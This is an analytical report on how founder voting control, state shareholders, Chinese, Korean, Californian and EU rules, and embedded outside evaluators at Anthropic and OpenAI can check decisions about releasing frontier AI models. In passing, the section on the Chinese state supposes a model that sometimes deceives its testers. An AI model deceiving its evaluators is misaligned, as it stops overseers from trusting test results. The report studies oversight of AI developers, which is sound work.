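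Investors seem willing to accept founder control. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with several classes have outperformed comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares in those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of promising companies can demand better terms, so their extra votes may not have caused the higher returns. But the figures weaken the argument that investors always need the power to dismiss a founder.

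DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has an unusual degree of control over the company, since its commercial investors reportedly accepted no votes, no board seats and a five-year lock-up. He has used this freedom to pursue research and release models openly. He could also use it to delay a dangerous model, though nobody has reported that he has done so.

Voting control protects a founder from dismissal, but the company still needs money. 舒书 (2026) suggested in *DeepSeek的悖论*, an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, that DeepSeek could face trouble when its lock-up ends, because investors might all want to leave just as employees became free to sell their shares. Anthropic had about $70.7 billion of commitments falling due in the year from October 2026, or nearly $200 million a day. Most of its commitments are for computing power. It expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, so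 it can afford some delay. But a long delay could worry suppliers that also finance the company, and Zinner points out that these suppliers have contractual rights beyond those attached to their non-voting shares.

### Anthropic gives up a promise

A founder with enough power to keep a promise that hurts the business can also drop that promise. Anthropic's policy had been to stop training or releasing more capable models when it lacked the necessary safeguards, whatever its competitors did, but it gave up that commitment in February 2026.

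Anthropic explained its reasons in the new version of its scaling policy. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. TIME reported that month that Anthropic would still consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company also promised to publish more about its risks and safety plans.

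The argument is reasonable, and it is awkward for defenders of founder control, whose case is mainly about investors who want returns too soon. Anthropic's stated reason was competition, and even a founder with every vote can't stop a competitor from releasing a model. In Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and it told investors that it would lose to its competitors if it failed to build AI that improves AI.

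In February, a board and a trust set up to protect Anthropic's mission let the company give up its best-known safety promise, perhaps because they agreed that the promise no longer made sense. The founders did not yet have their special share, which The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported would give the company's leaders extra votes for the first time. The decision is therefore not evidence of how founders use such power. Now that the founders have a majority of the general vote, outside shareholders who want the promise back have even less chance of getting it.

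Mowshowitz also thinks that, in the filing, Anthropic played down both the danger of advanced AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Investors who bought shares based on that description may object to an expensive delay, though they couldn't outvote the founders to prevent it.

### When a company accepts a weaker model

Suppose that Kestrel, the invented developer, removes material about cyberattacks from a new model's training data, accepting a weaker product to make misuse harder. The model scores 80 percent on a hacking test, compared with 30 percent for its predecessor. It would have scored 90 percent with the material left in.

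Removing the material reduces Kestrel's potential improvement from 60 points to 50 and doubles the share of tasks the model fails, from 10 to 20 percent. This is a substantial loss for a company whose customers include programmers, because much of the knowledge needed to attack software is also useful for securing it. But the new model is still far better at hacking than the previous one, and if Kestrel publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further on the removed material.

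The decision would be some evidence that Kestrel is willing to give up performance to limit misuse. Delaying the launch or keeping the weights private would be stronger evidence, since Kestrel could lose customers by doing either. If Kestrel were preparing to list, reassuring regulators and investors might also be a motive.

An analyst could learn nothing from this about the power of Kestrel's safety committee. The test scores would be the same whether the founder ordered the removal herself, readily agreed when her engineers suggested it, or gave in when the committee insisted. A record showing that she wanted to keep the material and the committee refused would be evidence of the committee's power, as would a rule that prevented her from putting it back into the next model without the committee's consent.

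### Whether the founder is careful and whether anyone could correct her

An analyst should ask separately whether the person in control is careful and whether anyone could correct that person. The best evidence of care is what a founder has given up for safety, such as revenue, a lead over competitors or part of a model's performance. Public warnings are much weaker evidence. Musk, for example, signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and founded xAI the same year.

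The answer to the second question depends on votes, contracts and the rules for appointing and dismissing people. A founder's good record can't make up for a bad answer, because even a careful founder may misjudge a test result, trust an engineer who is wrong, change her mind after a bad year, or die and leave her shares to someone else. At Anthropic, the founders' share of control will end when enough of them have left, while the trust's does not expire, so the company may become easier to correct as its founders retire.

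Equally, a board that could correct a careless founder may not want to. If its members care more about the share price than she does, their power to overrule her could make the company less safe. In the example of the three-month delay, an independent board that considered only profits would have released the model.

A careful founder can make herself easier to correct by accepting a limit that she can't lift alone. At MiniMax, Yan Junjie could have a safety committee's powers written into the company's articles, which he can't amend alone. Liang can amend DeepSeek's articles alone, so he would have to give up some of his votes or sign a contract that an outside body could enforce.

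## Law, the state and outside evaluators as checks

Liang Wenfeng can remove any director of DeepSeek, but he doesn't control the officials who register its services or those who will decide whether it may list in Shanghai. Outside shareholders, regulators, courts and visiting evaluators can put pressure on a company whose founder controls the votes. Regulators have the most power to stop a release, though they may use it for reasons unrelated to a safety body's objections.

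### State shareholders in China

A national AI fund held 0.28 percent of DeepSeek in August 2026, reportedly the only outside stake with voting rights. Because DeepSeek is a limited liability company, even a shareholder this small may read the minutes of shareholders' meetings and ask to inspect the accounting books, but these records are unlikely to contain a model's test results. If DeepSeek becomes a joint-stock company, the fund's current stake will be too small to put a proposal to a meeting, which requires 1 percent, or to inspect the books, which requires 3 percent held for at least 180 days.

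The state has more money in Moonshot but may have no more influence over its votes. WireScreen traced 18.1 percent of Moonshot's Beijing company to eighteen government bodies, from the national pension fund with 7.4 percent down to a district office with 0.1 percent. All of them invested indirectly, through funds and partnerships, whose general partners normally cast the votes. Even if they could have voted their full shares together, Yang Zhilin would have outvoted them with the 51.8 percent he had in August.

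A small stake can come with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1 percent of a major Chinese subsidiary of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. Nobody has reported a similar right at DeepSeek, but an analyst should look for one in any prospectus.

### What Chinese regulators can stop

Ant Group, the payments company that Jack Ma controlled, planned to raise about $34 billion by listing in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. Ma publicly criticised financial regulators on 24 October. They summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day. Ma held slightly more than half of Ant's votes through the general partner of two partnerships, much as Liang controls DeepSeek, so the other shareholders could not have outvoted him. In January 2023 Ant announced that his share of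 the votes would fall to about 6 percent.

DeepSeek is now approaching the same stage. It has hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). Regulators could make approval depend on better safety procedures. But DeepSeek's second funding round raised almost twice its initial target, TechNode reported, so the company could probably afford to delay the listing. Regulators also have less leverage after a listing, when a company needs their approval mainly for new share sales.

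Registration gives officials more regular control. Since August 2023, a company has had to assess the security of any generative AI service that could influence public opinion, and register it, before offering it to the mainland public. A technical standard requires that at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers be acceptable and that the model refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer. A service that fails can't legally launch, even if the company's founder wants to release it.

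These tests mostly cover what a model writes, such as banned political content, discrimination or false information. A model could pass them and still be good at finding ways to break into computer systems. The registration rules also don't apply to models that a company uses only internally or offers only to users abroad.

Export controls that China proposed in October 2026 would cover part of that gap. They cover 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models and AI agents, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). They would apply to transferring a model or running it on servers overseas, but not to foreign users reaching it through a website or app. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) reported a post by an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, which said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already received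 approval for global use of their models. If officials can approve the open release of a model, they can presumably also refuse it.

Courts normally act only after harm has occurred. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes an opinion from the Supreme People's Court under which a provider of generative AI software is liable only if it was at fault. According to the official commentary, developers of more autonomous systems owe a greater duty of care. If a founder released a model that a safety committee had put on hold, the committee's minutes could help an injured person prove fault. That possibility might deter a founder from overriding the committee, or lead the founder to prevent its objections from being recorded.

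### Whether the state wants what a safety body wants

The optimistic view is that the Chinese government has strong reasons to prevent an AI disaster and can act without worrying about a company's share price. A serious accident could threaten public order, which the authorities care about greatly. The national AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, lists loss of human control and help with biological weapons among AI's risks, although it is not binding. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) argues in its title that China already has the means to stop a dangerous release.

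Sceptics can point out that the same government finances and promotes the industry. Lazarus (2026) reported in *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* that DeepSeek's first outside investment came from the state. A State Council plan from August 2025 aims for more than 70 percent use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Officials who want Chinese models to spread quickly might side with the founder against a cautious committee. They might also want to keep a dangerous capability for themselves. Regulators did halt Ant's listing, but that doesn't settle the argument, because they had real concerns about Ant's lending and Ma had just insulted them.

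Official support for delaying a model's release probably depends on the danger. If a committee at DeepSeek found that a model could break into Chinese banks, officials would have strong reason to back a delay, but if it found that the model sometimes deceived its testers, they might see a technical problem for engineers to fix after launch. The committee would also need a way to tell officials what it had found, and its members might fear for their jobs if they went to a regulator without the founder's permission.

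### Changes to Korean company law

South Korea has taken a different route, giving outside shareholders more influence over company boards. It has amended its Commercial Act in several stages since 2025:

| In force | Change |
|---|---|
| 22 July 2025 | Directors owe a duty of loyalty to shareholders as well as to the company |
| 23 July 2026 | Independent directors must make up at least a third of a listed company's board, up from a quarter; a stricter 3 percent cap applies when shareholders elect audit committee members |
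| 10 September 2026 | Large listed companies can no longer opt out of cumulative voting, and must elect at least two audit committee members separately from the other directors |

According to Crowe (2025), the independent director rule takes effect on 22 July 2026, and companies have a further year to comply. The rule changes little at companies like Samsung Electronics and Naver, because listed companies with assets of at least 2 trillion won already needed a majority of independent directors.

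Directors' duty to shareholders should make it harder for them to favour a controlling family, for example by selling an affiliate cheaply. It doesn't require them to protect the public. Shareholders might sue if directors ignored a safety hold and the release went badly, but that threat works best when the damage falls on the company.

A further amendment, dated to 6 March 2026 by Global Law Experts' *South Korea Corporate Governance Reform 2026* (2026), generally requires companies to cancel their treasury shares. Treasury shares carry no votes, so cancelling them doesn't change anyone's voting power, but it prevents the company from selling them to an ally of the owner. If SK Inc. sold its 24.6 percent to an ally of Chey Tae-won, his side's votes would rise from 33 percent to almost 50.

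### The arithmetic of cumulative voting

Suppose *N* seats are open and outside shareholders have a fraction *x* of the votes cast. Cumulative voting lets them put *N* × *x* votes behind a single candidate. To win every seat, the owner has to spread *N* × (1 − *x*) votes over *N* candidates, or 1 − *x* for each. The outsiders win a seat if *N* × *x* is more than 1 − *x*, or equivalently if *x* is more than 1/(*N* + 1).

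The outsiders need more than 11.1 percent of the votes cast when eight seats are up for election, and more than 25 percent when only three are. An owner can therefore weaken the reform by shrinking the board or electing fewer directors at a time.

Companies have responded to cumulative voting with proposals that could weaken it. Hyosung Group affiliates proposed lowering their maximum board size from 16 to between 7 and 9, and Hanwha affiliates proposed extending directors' terms to as much as three years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Increase in Corporate Governance and Articles of Incorporation Amendments*. If every seat were open at once, Hyosung's change would raise the share of votes needed to elect one director from 5.9 percent to between 10 and 12.5 percent. If a nine-member board elected only three directors a year, the share would be 25 percent. Companies may still make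 board changes that could affect cumulative voting, but since November 2026 all 826 companies on KOSPI, Korea's main stock market, have had to explain them, as Park (2026) reported in *Korea tightens corporate governance disclosure rules to strengthen shareholder protections*.

At Naver, the National Pension Service and BlackRock together held about 15 percent in 2025. If 80 percent of all shares were voted, they would have 18.75 percent of the votes cast, enough to win a seat if five were open but not if four were. They would also have to agree on a candidate, who would still be in the minority on the board.

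### How the 3 percent cap can turn a vote

According to Park and colleagues, Korea caps each shareholder's votes for audit committee members at 3 percent, and since July 2026 the largest shareholder and related parties have had to share a single limit. Before then, an owner could get around the limit in some elections by spreading shares among affiliates.

A hypothetical Korean AI developer has 100 shares. The owner has 15 and four affiliates have 5 each. Three investment funds, with 9, 6 and 4 shares, back a rival candidate. Small shareholders cast 20 votes, and the holders of the remaining 26 shares don't vote.

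| | No cap | 3 votes per shareholder | 3 votes for the owner's whole side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner and four affiliates | 35 | 15 | 3 |
| Small shareholders who back the owner's candidate | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total for the owner's candidate | 43 | 23 | 11 |
| Three funds | 19 | 9 | 9 |
| Small shareholders who back the funds' candidate | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Total for the funds' candidate | 31 | 21 | 21 |

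The owner's candidate wins narrowly when each affiliate has its own limit and loses heavily when they share one.

The 3 percent voting cap can also help an incumbent chairman. In the Korea Zinc election of September 2026, the largest shareholders were an alliance trying to unseat the chairman, Choi Yun-beom. *Korea Zinc chairman's camp strengthens board control after winning audit committee seat* (Park, 2026) puts the alliance's stake at about 42.1 percent and that of Choi's side at about 38.76 percent, much of it held by friendly shareholders. The alliance had to share a single 3 percent limit, while shareholders friendly to Choi could each vote up to 3 percent. After the meeting, Choi's side had 12 of the 19 board seats.

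An audit committee elected this way normally reviews accounts, not AI models. A company could write AI safety into its charter, which would give the job to at least two directors whom the owner has little power to choose. The committee's safety decisions may not be as hard to reverse as its audit decisions, so the company should also protect them in its articles.

### What the AI Basic Act adds

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. It has rules for the largest models, and the criteria for applying them include training compute above 10²⁶ operations. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. When the law took effect, officials said that no Korean model met the criteria.

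The ministry can investigate violations and order a company to stop or correct them. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Such a fine is negligible for Samsung, so the power to issue orders matters much more.

Korean law does little to support a safety body inside a company. Park and colleagues explain that Korean companies have no general legal duty to appoint directors with AI expertise or set up an AI committee, and that boards have no AI-specific duty of oversight. Directors have a general duty to supervise risks, however, and could be liable if the company had no proper controls. Korea also has no general rule requiring a separate section on AI in annual reports, so an investor may learn about a disputed release only if the company considers it important enough to disclose.

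Since 2024, Korean financial companies have had to divide responsibility for internal controls and risk among named executives, and their boards must approve the division. If a similar rule applied to AI developers, Naver would have to name the executive who decides whether a service has met its safety standards.

### California and the European Union

California's law on advanced AI (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice both require developers to explain how they manage severe risks. The EU code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the binding AI Act.

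| | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations in training; the main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Internal responsibility | The developer describes how it makes sure that it follows its own safety framework | The developer assigns responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking risks |
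| Disclosure | A public framework, a public report with each new model, and reports of serious incidents to the state | A framework and model reports for the EU's AI Office, with public summaries where necessary |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against staff who work on severe risks; an anonymous channel for reports | No retaliation; yearly reminders to staff of the company's whistleblower policy |

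Neither gives a safety committee a veto. The EU code comes closer, because it calls for someone at board level to oversee these risks and someone in management to be responsible for them. A company could comply by making the chief executive responsible and having a committee chosen by the founder provide the oversight.

California's anonymous channel may be more useful at a founder-controlled company. The developer must tell its officers and directors about the reports at least every three months, except anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing. A researcher who saw the founder hide a test result could therefore reach the other directors without the founder's knowledge. At a company like DeepSeek, the founder could later replace those directors, but the researcher could also go to California's attorney general.

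The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 can both apply to foreign developers. The AI Act covers anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine such developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict or recall a model. California might struggle to enforce a penalty under SB 53 against a company with no staff or assets in the state.

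The size thresholds may exclude some Chinese and Korean models. Analysts commonly estimate training compute by multiplying a model's active parameters by the number of tokens, or fragments of text, it was trained on, and then by six. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Newer models are probably larger, but analysts can only repeat the calculation if the developer publishes both figures. The Commission's first list of signatories to the code, in August 2025, included no Chinese or Korean developers.

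### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some American developers have begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them.

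METR's first big report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that removal. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to supply the missing material because it could help competitors. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify.

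Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many social ties to the industry and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners have government authority. METR can't stop a release, but it can make an override harder to keep secret, and outsiders would probably notice if Anthropic ended the arrangement after a bad report.

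OpenAI's arrangements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce are more restricted. Sam Altman promised employee-like access in September 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of that promise. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) reports critics' complaints that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

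Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, describes the terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take concerns to it directly. This gives the committee a second source of information, since it otherwise depends largely on company leadership. But the pilot lasts only six weeks, and OpenAI decides which models Transluce sees. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can request other redactions.

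The participants in a METR exercise in early 2026 were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). No Chinese or Korean developer has publicly announced anything similar. Outsiders can test published weights without permission, as an American government centre did with DeepSeek's models in 2025, but only after release.

Kestrel could go further than OpenAI without changing its ownership. It could hire an evaluator for three years, have the evaluator send every result to the safety committee and the outside shareholders, and bind itself to announce publicly if it ended the contract early. The founder could still override a hold, but the outside shareholders would have the results and could see why the committee had refused.
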